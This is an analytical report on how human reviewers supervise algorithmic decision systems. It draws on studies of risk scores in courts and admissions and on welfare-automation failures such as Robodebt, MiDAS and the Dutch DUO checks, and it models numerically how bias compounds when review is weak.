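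Virginia gave its judges risk scores to use when sentencing people convicted of felonies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less as time went on. The state did not get the gains in public safety that the tool's designers had expected.

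Whether the leniency was a mistake depends on the purpose of sentencing. Young people reoffend more, so a judge who cares only about preventing crime should follow the score. But a judge may also think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same offence. The score doesn't measure blame, and comparing overrides with later arrests would count that judge's leniency as an error.

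Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that US courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Giving the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants went on to do. As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial covered only one judge, so it provides little evidence about how much judges differ, which was an important part of the findings in Kentucky.

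*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also describes an accidental test in Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high. As in Allegheny County, reviewers corrected errors in one direction better than in the other, but in Maryland this benefited the defendant.

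### Two equally good models, two different scores

Suppose two models each make the right prediction for 80 of 100 applicants. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 40 of the 100. Such disagreement between similarly accurate models is called *predictive multiplicity*. It is a problem for fairness because an applicant's score can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as which years of data a developer used.

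Lee and colleagues studied the problem in an experiment at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and wanted another signal to help staff decide which applications to read closely. The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, Model 1 on the previous year's applicants and Model 2 on the previous two years'. In tests on other applicants, the two models ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one about equally often (87% and 88% of the time in one test).

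Both models scored each applicant from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, most often in the middle of the range. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. This let the researchers vary the scores without knowingly giving anyone a worse one. Officers also had the essays, recommendation letters and school background, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically.

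The table covers the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed.

| | Applicants | Admitted if officers saw the higher score | Admitted if officers saw the lower score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| All | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The effect did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart, although one would expect it to if officers were following the score. It was no clearer among the 3,561 applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had a better chance of getting in. It was also not significant for women, first-generation students, international students or students from under-represented minorities.

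Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. They seem right that there was no large effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an effect of 1 point, which is just inside the interval, would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The result also has two possible explanations, as the researchers acknowledge. Officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have relied on them but treated a 6 and an 8 as about the same. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but this doesn't support Lee and colleagues' description of the scores as consequential. The models had learned to predict this university's decisions, so the pattern would appear even if every officer had ignored the scores.

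### Why the admissions result does not show that the models were fair

The experiment compared two models trained on the same university's past decisions. If those decisions undervalued students from poor schools, both models could score such students too low. Switching between the models would then make no difference to admissions, even if their shared bias affected who got in. To measure that effect, the university would have needed a group of applicants whom officers judged without any score, and an independent way to assess who deserved a place.

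Model 2 scored first-generation students and students from under-represented minorities about half a point higher on average than Model 1 did. This apparently didn't lead to a detectable difference in the offers admissions officers made. But we can't tell from this gap whether either model scored these students correctly.

The experiment also does not show that officers were supervising the system. Someone who never looks at the score will not be affected by its errors, but will not report them either.

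### Why field and laboratory results differ

People in the American hiring experiment matched a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly, while officers in the admissions study hardly reacted to a changed score. But the hiring participants saw recommendations of particular candidates, whereas the officers saw a rough number. When the two models disagreed, their numbers were only about two points apart on average. The officers' small response to that difference doesn't mean they would resist a list of people to admit.

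The biggest reason for the difference is probably how much other information the reviewers had. The hiring participants had little else to go on when they chose between similar candidates, while Allegheny staff had the call and the family's file, and admissions officers had whole applications. Lee and colleagues cite similar evidence from a trial at Georgia State University, where roughly two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly relied on information the algorithm didn't have. But the Greek teachers had all the information they needed and still left much of the error in the mark uncorrected, so information alone doesn't guarantee a correction.

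A default decision can also increase a score's average influence while leaving room for prejudice when reviewers depart from it. The admissions score came with no recommendation, but the Greek teachers started from a proposed decision. In Allegheny County, closing a high-scoring report required a supervisor's approval. The investigation rate for children in the mandatory category rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, although staff and supervisors still closed many such reports. Kentucky's judges also had a default but departed from it unevenly.

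Expertise helps people disagree with a score, but it doesn't ensure that they do so fairly. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. As senior staff retire, an office could lose the people most able to notice a bad score. But Kentucky's judges were also experts, and their departures from the scores widened the racial gap.

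High stakes may make reviewers more careful, but can also make them cautious in one direction. A caseworker who closes a report on a child who later dies faces far worse consequences than one who orders an unnecessary visit. This would explain why Allegheny staff corrected low scores better than high ones, and why both changed decisions in Douglas County moved towards investigating. The Colorado trial is a counterexample. Grimon and Mills think a low score may have given teams the confidence to leave some Black families alone.

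Time is the hardest factor to judge because none of these field studies varied it. Douglas County's teams had an average of 12 minutes per report and could debate it with colleagues, while the hiring participants worked alone and had less than a minute per CV. These differences probably mattered, so an agency that cut its meetings to two minutes could not assume that its staff would keep behaving like Douglas County's.

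The field studies also come from an unusual set of workplaces. Their managers let researchers in, several trained their staff to treat the score as one piece of evidence, and Allegheny County was open about its software fault. An agency whose staff approve recommendations without checking them, or one that has removed the reviewer altogether, has much less reason to let researchers study it.

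## Finding out whether anyone is still supervising

Most of what we know about such agencies comes from courts, inquiries and auditors. Many of the failures they describe left evidence that an assessor could have found years earlier.

| How supervision is lost | Sign in the logs | Sign in the staffing | Sign in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation removes the reviewer | Decisions go out seconds after the output, with no employee's name attached | Reviewers' jobs disappeared when the system arrived | Letters go out unless the person objects |
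| The output becomes the default | Nearly all changes follow a complaint | Nobody has the job of checking accepted outputs | Staff must justify departing from an output but not accepting it |
| Cases outgrow the time for them | The usual time per case is shorter than the time it takes to read the file | Cases grow faster than the number of reviewers | Staff have targets for cases closed but none for errors found |
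| Staff can't see the reasons | Reviewers confirm scores without opening the records behind them | Nobody in the office can explain a score | The manual explains what to do with a score but not what goes into it |
| Staff lack the authority to depart from the output | Managers reverse most overrides | Reviewers are too junior to change a decision | The rules fix the outcome once the system has flagged someone |
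| Skills fade | Staff make more mistakes when the system is down | Few people remember doing the job without it | Staff never practise without it |

Time per case is often the easiest sign to check. At about 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word essay takes eight minutes to read, so a lecturer who confirms 30 marks in an hour can't have read all the essays. A longer time doesn't prove that the lecturer read an essay, because ten minutes with the file open may include a phone call.

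### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its central calculation needed no artificial intelligence, only division. The Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method:

1. The department took a person's income for the whole year from tax records.
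2. It divided that income equally among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to prove it, the department demanded money back.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit of A$540 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the department spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights and infers that she was earning A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming.

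Based on the average, and under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she should have received only A$90 a fortnight. The department bills her for the other A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850 that she doesn't owe. The average also understates her income for the months when she was working, but she claimed nothing in those months, so that error doesn't reduce her bill.

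Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work. It was especially inaccurate for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide (The Conversation, *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*).

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was a reason to investigate. Compliance officers examined the file, contacted the person and could use legal powers to get information from employers, according to royal commission text reproduced by the association Self-Employed Australia. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

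Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to a royal commission figure cited in barnoldlaw's legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 cases a week, largely by leaving recipients to do the officers' work, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier.

Supervision failed higher up too. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received internal legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after heavy public criticism and concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully.

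The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the department was helping to prepare the proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people the royal commission had referred to it. According to the royal commission, officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but withheld the instructions behind it, which would have shown that the lawyers were describing much the same scheme. An assessor should therefore ask what question the lawyers answered, as well as what they concluded.

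The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. The royal commission reached the same view in 2023, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

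The Federal Court approved a first settlement of the Robodebt class action in 2021. The headline figure was A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reports that the judge saw "a massive failure of public administration" but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the royal commission had uncovered much more about what officials knew.

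According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for a share, an average of roughly A$3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, while those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

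The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes a later, related problem in Australia, where a system kept cancelling jobseekers' payments automatically after the law had changed. An assessor can check for this by comparing when the law and the software were each last changed.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already introduced a similar system, MiDAS, in October 2013. For nearly two years, it could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. As a federal appeals court described it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and, like Robodebt, spread earnings evenly, but over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden their wages.

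The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If nobody answered within ten days, it could treat silence as grounds for a fraud finding. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take both from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from that period. It concluded in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. (An earlier review of about 22,000 automated findings had put the error rate at 93%.)

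Staff may have roughly halved the error rate, or they may have received clearer cases, since the cases weren't assigned at random. Even if staff did reduce errors, nearly 10,000 false accusations still got through a process that included a person. An agency that reports "some human involvement" has therefore given an assessor little information.

Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

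### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials took part at every stage of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayments. From 2013 the authority used a model to choose which benefit applications to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who was supposed to review them by hand.

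According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official got no explanation of why an application had scored highly. This makes real supervision very difficult, because an official who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the model made a mistake or they missed what it detected. Asking the family for more documents may then feel like the safe choice.

People, not the model, decided what happened next. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might owe all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as deliberately or grossly negligent, which made it much harder for them to repay in affordable instalments.

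The model did not select all the victims either. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped payments to a few hundred families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her managers did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

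If the authority had chosen families at random but kept the same repayment rules, small mistakes would still have ruined people, though fewer of them would have been foreign nationals. If it had kept the model but asked only for the missing €300, foreign nationals would still have been checked more often, but their bills would have been much smaller. The model therefore partly explains who suffered, but very little of how much they had to repay. An assessor who examined only the software would have missed the repayment rules, which did more of the damage.

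### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, the dispute is about automated checks that applicants could do little to challenge. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, and it now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with little or no income. Under rules from 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency then checked their names against government databases and asked their banks how much money had come in that month.

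Any total above R624 disqualified the applicant, even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else. When the database and bank checks gave different results, the bank check decided the outcome. Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared the rules behind both checks invalid. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) noted that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and found it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date. The order also allowed people to apply at the agency's offices and submit new evidence on appeal. Twala agreed with the state that such a large grant needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the state was using these checks to save money by excluding eligible people. The National Treasury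 had argued that no other method could establish people's income as reliably as the bank check.

Nobody knows how many people the checks wrongly excluded. A 2021 research report cited in the case suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, but this estimate was based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, not on a review of individual cases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links the online process to a fall in recipients from 16 million to 5.6 million. That overstates what the figures can prove, because the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 in April 2022.

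The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for the social development department argued that its staff could never do by hand what the online system does for 15 million people a month. Counsel for the applicants replied that there were a million appeals a month and that 99% failed, which he called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

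If reviewers consult the same records and accept no new evidence, an appeal will usually produce the same answer, right or wrong. A 99% failure rate for appeals might therefore be reassuring only if someone had looked at each case afresh.

The department has a point about scale. Checking 15 million cases a month by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 17,000 full-time staff. Checking a million appeals would take only about 1,100, so people could review some cases without reviewing all of them.

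Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant. The government is holding back its plans for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### The UK trial of AI marking

Supervision can also weaken when everyone involved wants to keep it. In 2025 Jisc, a non-profit body that supports technology in UK colleges and universities, began a year-long trial of AI marking and feedback. According to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, staff at 38 institutions tried the education tools Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Another strand used general tools such as ChatGPT. Jisc imposed few rules, but it required a person to oversee all marking and feedback.

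Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) warns that an AI assessment that looks comprehensive can steer educators' judgement, and that they may only glance at the essay before clicking "next". Jisc doesn't attribute this to laziness, since the institutions wanted to reduce workload and a lecturer who carefully checks both the essay and the AI's comments may not save any time.

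Jisc prefers the educator to read the work and make notes before seeing the AI's feedback. The AI then checks the work against the marking criteria and writes up the comments in detail. Suppose an essay normally takes 20 minutes, 12 to read and judge it and 8 to write comments. If checking the AI's draft takes 4 minutes, the lecturer saves 4 minutes, or a fifth of the total. A lecturer who saves 15 minutes on each essay has almost certainly stopped reading properly.

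Graide suggests comments based on what the same educator wrote about similar work, rather than using a language model. That makes the suggestions easier to check, although they could also repeat the educator's own prejudices.

Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reported in May that the trial may not save academics any time in the long run. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI, told the magazine that the benefit might instead be richer and quicker feedback for the same effort. That is a reasonable aim, but many institutions joined the trial for a different reason.

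These early findings came from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations, which help identify problems but don't measure how long marking took or how often educators missed an AI's mistake. Jisc published a further report on 3 November 2026. Student Voice AI's *Jisc AI marking and feedback pilot*, a company blog post, says the report favours using AI for limited tasks, such as expanding an educator's notes, while the educator still makes the judgements.

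### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Some academics worry about more than time. One critic of the trial feared "the devaluation of marking as a core element of our work" (Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’*). Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology, has warned that universities could lose "the craft of feedback" (Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*). Both warnings are arguments rather than measurements, and the best measurements come from other fields.

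The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

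These were experienced doctors, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. But the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain the result. Doctors may also have grown used to the AI's prompts and paid less attention without them, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a real loss of ability.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Supervising software depends much more on that kind of thinking than on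 manual control.

The case closest to office work comes from a qualitative study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023). It describes an accounting firm that had automated the management of its clients' fixed assets. When the firm stopped using the software, staff found that they no longer understood the work well enough to do it easily themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

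It is uncertain how far these findings apply to caseworkers or lecturers. A doctor looking for a growth has seconds to notice it on a moving image, while a caseworker can reread a file. But the doctors and pilots had learned to work without automation. A caseworker who joins after the system arrives may never learn to, so an assessor looking for a decline in that person's skills won't find one.

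## Working out the combined effect of bias and weak review

The number of people a biased system harms depends on how often it wrongly flags people and what share of those flags reviewers remove. These effects multiply, so moderate bias and moderately weak review can together cause a lot of harm.

### The same bias under different reviewers

Suppose an office receives 10,000 benefit claims from each of two groups, and 9,800 of the claims in each group are correct. The system wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims in group A (490) and 10% in group B (980). A reviewer then either clears each flag or stops the payment. The table shows how many people with correct claims lose their payments.

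| False flags that reviewers clear | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 980 | 490 | 2 |
| 20% in both groups | 392 | 784 | 392 | 2 |
| 80% in both groups | 98 | 196 | 98 | 2 |
| 80% in A, 60% in B | 98 | 392 | 294 | 4 |
| 80% in A, 90% in B | 98 | 98 | 0 | 1 |

Reviewers who clear 80% of the false flags in both groups spare 1,176 people, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 490 people to 98. But someone in group B with a correct claim is still twice as likely as someone in group A to lose the money. To remove the bias, reviewers would have to clear 90% of group B's false flags while clearing 80% of group A's, and they have no reason to try this if they don't know that the system is biased.

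Appeals can widen the gap further. Take the fourth row, and suppose that every appeal succeeds but only a quarter of the wronged people in group B appeal, compared with half in group A. That leaves 49 people wronged in group A and 294 in group B, a ratio of six, even though the appeal body treated everyone alike. In general, the share of people with correct claims who end up wronged is:

w = f(1 − c)(1 − a)

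Here *f* is the false-flag rate, *c* is the share of false flags that reviewers clear, and *a* is the share of the remaining wrong decisions that appeals reverse. The final ratio between the groups is the product of the ratios at each stage, in this case 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6.

A higher ratio doesn't always mean more harm. If reviewers cleared 95% of false flags in group A and 90% in group B, the ratio before appeals would again be four, but only about 25 people in group A and 98 in group B would lose their money. Both groups would be better off than if reviewers cleared 80% in each.

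### How the Dutch student-grant checks worked

Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. For vocational students the difference was about €206 a month in 2024, so some may be tempted to register at an aunt's address and stay at home. From 2012 to June 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO) chose whose address to check with the help of a risk score. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* describes the process, which had five stages:

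1. An algorithm with fixed rules gave each student between 0 and 180 points. Younger students and those registered near their parents got more points, because DUO assumed that they were more likely to live at home. The algorithm also applied a weight of 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.
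2. A DUO employee went through the list in order of score and chose whom to visit.
3. Outside inspectors visited without warning. If they couldn't carry out the visit, they could question the neighbours.
4. DUO decided whether the student had broken the rules. If so, it reclaimed about €2,000 for each year and could add a fine.
5. The student had six weeks to object to DUO, and could then go to court.

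The weight for education could change a student's risk category. For a student who scored 60 points on age and distance, a basic vocational course raised the score to 72, which counted as high risk, while a university course lowered it to 48, which counted as average.

A change in the law in December 2011 had also made it easier to find against students. DUO now only had to show it was plausible that a student did not live at the registered address, rather than prove that the student lived with their parents.

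Mohammed, a former student, told Amnesty that he had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. Inspectors visited four times during the day, when he was often out at his internship or his job as a taxi driver. Three neighbours then said they had never seen "a student" there. A court let DUO reclaim about €1,270 on this evidence but cancelled a €635 fine, because a fine required stronger proof.

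### Where the disparity arose

In 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied totals on students' origins, so auditors could compare the groups at each stage. The table uses 2014 figures from Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). A student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
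|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no breach found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Breach found | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Objected (whole of 2014) | 1,290 | 85.2% |

The algorithm was twice as likely to give a high-risk rating to students with a non-European background as to students of Dutch origin. Staff were then 6.2 times as likely to select them for a visit.

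The employees' choices therefore contributed more to the gap than the score did. The audit's figures imply that if staff had drawn names at random within each risk category, about 32% of the students they selected would have had a non-European background. The actual share was about 63%. In 2019 these students made up 39% of recipients and 38% of the high-risk category, but 69% of those selected. (The score still had some effect in 2019. It put many students with a non-European background in an "unknown" category, which staff rarely checked.)

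Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced, but its study did not cover how the bias arose at this stage. One likely cause is the work instructions, which told staff to look for students who lived near their parents or with relatives, and to leave out those in student housing. Algorithm Audit's earlier report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), shows the effect of counting distance twice. Students in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score, but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

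Other evidence suggests prejudice. The consultancy PwC, which investigated the checks for the education ministry, found that staff had selected more students in areas with many immigrants, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports another PwC finding, that it was known by 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". The score came into use two years later, so the human bias may predate it. The score may also have absorbed some of that bias, because its designers relied on their own experience and "common sense".

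### Why more visits do not explain everything

Excessive checking appears to be only part of the reason so many breaches were found among students with a non-European background, although Algorithm Audit largely attributes the number to it. By Algorithm Audit's figures, these students received about six times as many visits per head as everyone else, but DUO found breaches among them at about 22 times the rate. The rest of the difference arose because about 60% of visits to these students led to a finding, compared with about 16% of visits to others.

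One common test of biased searches treats a higher success rate as a sign that officials search a group too little. That test assumes the findings are correct, which is doubtful when a few neighbours' statements can be enough to support a finding. Students with a non-European background may have broken the rules more often, or they may have found it harder to prove where they lived, especially if they lived with relatives. Inspectors and neighbours may also have had fixed ideas about what a student looks like.

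Random checks could have helped separate these explanations, but DUO's two samples covered only 387 and 293 students and included about 14 and 11 breaches, which is too few to compare groups. The harm to students who had done nothing wrong is clearer. Those with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no breach.

Objections left the gap roughly unchanged. They succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin, and students with a non-European background made up about the same share of objectors as of those found in breach. In the formula, *a* was roughly equal for both groups, so the ratio stayed about the same. Someone auditing only the objections would have found nothing unfair. Amnesty cites journalists' figures that one in five of more than 6,000 objections succeeded, as did a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases.

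### A decade without a proper evaluation

DUO had several chances to notice the problem. Its random checks in 2014 and 2017 could have shown that age and type of education did not reliably predict misuse, as Algorithm Audit established years later from the same data. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, DUO examined whether the score discriminated directly and concluded that it didn't. It seems not to have considered indirect discrimination.

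The main argument for the system was that targeted checks found breaches in 35–39% of cases, compared with under 4% in the random samples. This large difference probably means that the process found some real misuse more efficiently. But the comparison relies on DUO's own findings being correct, and it can't show how much of the difference came from the score and how much from the employees' choices.

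Random checks since the summer of 2023 have found breaches in only 0.54% of cases. DUO now lets students submit more information after a visit, which may partly explain why the rate has fallen. If it does, some of the earlier findings were probably wrong.

The education minister stopped the risk-based selection immediately after journalists reported in June 2023 that nearly all the students whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. The government apologised in March 2024. That November, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated EU data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). The authority also criticised DUO for failing to evaluate the algorithm, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

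On 29 October 2024 the Overijssel District Court ruled in one student's case that DUO could not use its evidence because it had obtained it through discriminatory selection. Without that evidence, DUO's decision had no basis. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, announced that DUO would reverse all fines and repayment demands resulting from the old selection process. The minister expected this to affect about 10,000 students and accepted that some of them had deliberately misused the grant. DUO could no longer establish who had been entitled to the money.

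Holstege and colleagues report that the compensation plan came to €61 million, or roughly €6,000 per student. A wrong selection method can therefore be expensive even when some of its findings were right.

The ministry still wants to develop a new form of risk-based selection. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism recommends ending data-driven profiling in public services. If DUO had dropped the score but kept the employees' selection rules, much of the disparity would have remained.

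### When reviewers' decisions become training data

DUO's algorithm followed fixed rules, so it didn't learn from these findings. Many newer systems do learn from past decisions, so a reviewer's mistake can become an example of what the next model should look for.

In the invented benefits office, 200 of the 10,000 claims in each group are incorrect. Suppose the system flags 100 of these in each group and reviewers uphold all 100. Suppose reviewers also clear 80% of the false flags in group A and 60% in group B.

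| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 590 | 1,080 |
| Flags on claims that really are incorrect | 100 | 100 |
| Flags that reviewers uphold | 198 | 492 |
| True precision | 17% | 9% |
| Precision according to the office's records | 34% | 46% |

A model trained on these records would learn that incorrect claims are about 2.5 times as common in group B, although the true rates are equal. Dividing by the number of cases checked can correct for uneven checking, but here it only reduces the false gap to about 1.4 times. In the records, flags on group B still look more reliable than flags on group A, when they are about half as reliable.

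An audit like DWP's, which counts every upheld flag as correct, would make the same mistake and might even recommend more checks on group B. Successful appeals help only if the office corrects the training records as well as paying the money owed. Even then, people who were wronged but never appealed remain recorded as having made incorrect claims.

DUO could get better labels for a new model by using only random checks. If it kept finding breaches in 0.54% of them, it would need over 90,000 checks to collect 500 examples of breaches. An agency in that position may reasonably decide that the model isn't worth building.

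A model can also exaggerate a small bias in the decisions it learns from. The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot demonstrated this in 2024, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, when the correct share was 50%. A model trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time. This can happen because a model's best guess in an ambiguous case is often the more common answer in its training data.

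### When people keep a system's bias

Glickman and Sharot then had new participants work with the biased model, and they became more inclined to answer "sad" themselves. In another task, people estimated the movement of dots before seeing an AI's answer. Over time, these initial estimates shifted towards the AI's bias, so people weren't only copying the answer on the screen. An accurate AI improved people's judgement.

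The researchers also tested a social stereotype. After people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of which showed white men, they were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager.

In 2023, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested more directly what happens when people stop getting AI advice. In three experiments, participants classified images in a simulated medical task, some with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those participants often repeated the AI's mistakes, and they kept making the same kind of mistake when they later worked without it.

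A plausible explanation is that people learn from the system's answers. A new caseworker who sees hundreds of high scores for young people living near their parents may conclude that such people are usually dishonest. The caseworker would still believe this after the score was switched off, and might attribute the belief to experience.

Vicente and Matute's repeated result and Glickman and Sharot's work with different tasks support each other, although neither directly replicates the other. The effect seems real in short experiments, but it is much less certain how long it lasts or whether it affects trained officials who can check their judgements against a case file.

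Evidence from real offices gives some reason for doubt. Child protection teams in Douglas County often dismissed scores they disagreed with, and Virginia's judges used risk scores less over time. People who ignore a system have less opportunity to absorb its bias. But neither place switched its tool off and then compared decisions, so these cases are not failed replications.

DUO's records can't resolve this either. Its staff may have learned from the score, but reports of biased selection predate it. To measure what staff had learned, an agency would need to know how they made decisions both before and after using the system.

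### When review reduces, passes on or adds to bias

Review reduces bias if reviewers catch a larger share of the false flags in the group that suffers more of them. To do this, they usually need information that the system lacks and that doesn't contain the same bias. They also need the authority to act on it. The best real-world evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where staff in Allegheny County kept the racial gap well below what the tool alone would have produced. That comparison relies on a simulation, and trials elsewhere have included too few Black children to measure the effect precisely. There is much less evidence that reviewers reduce bias in benefit offices or universities.

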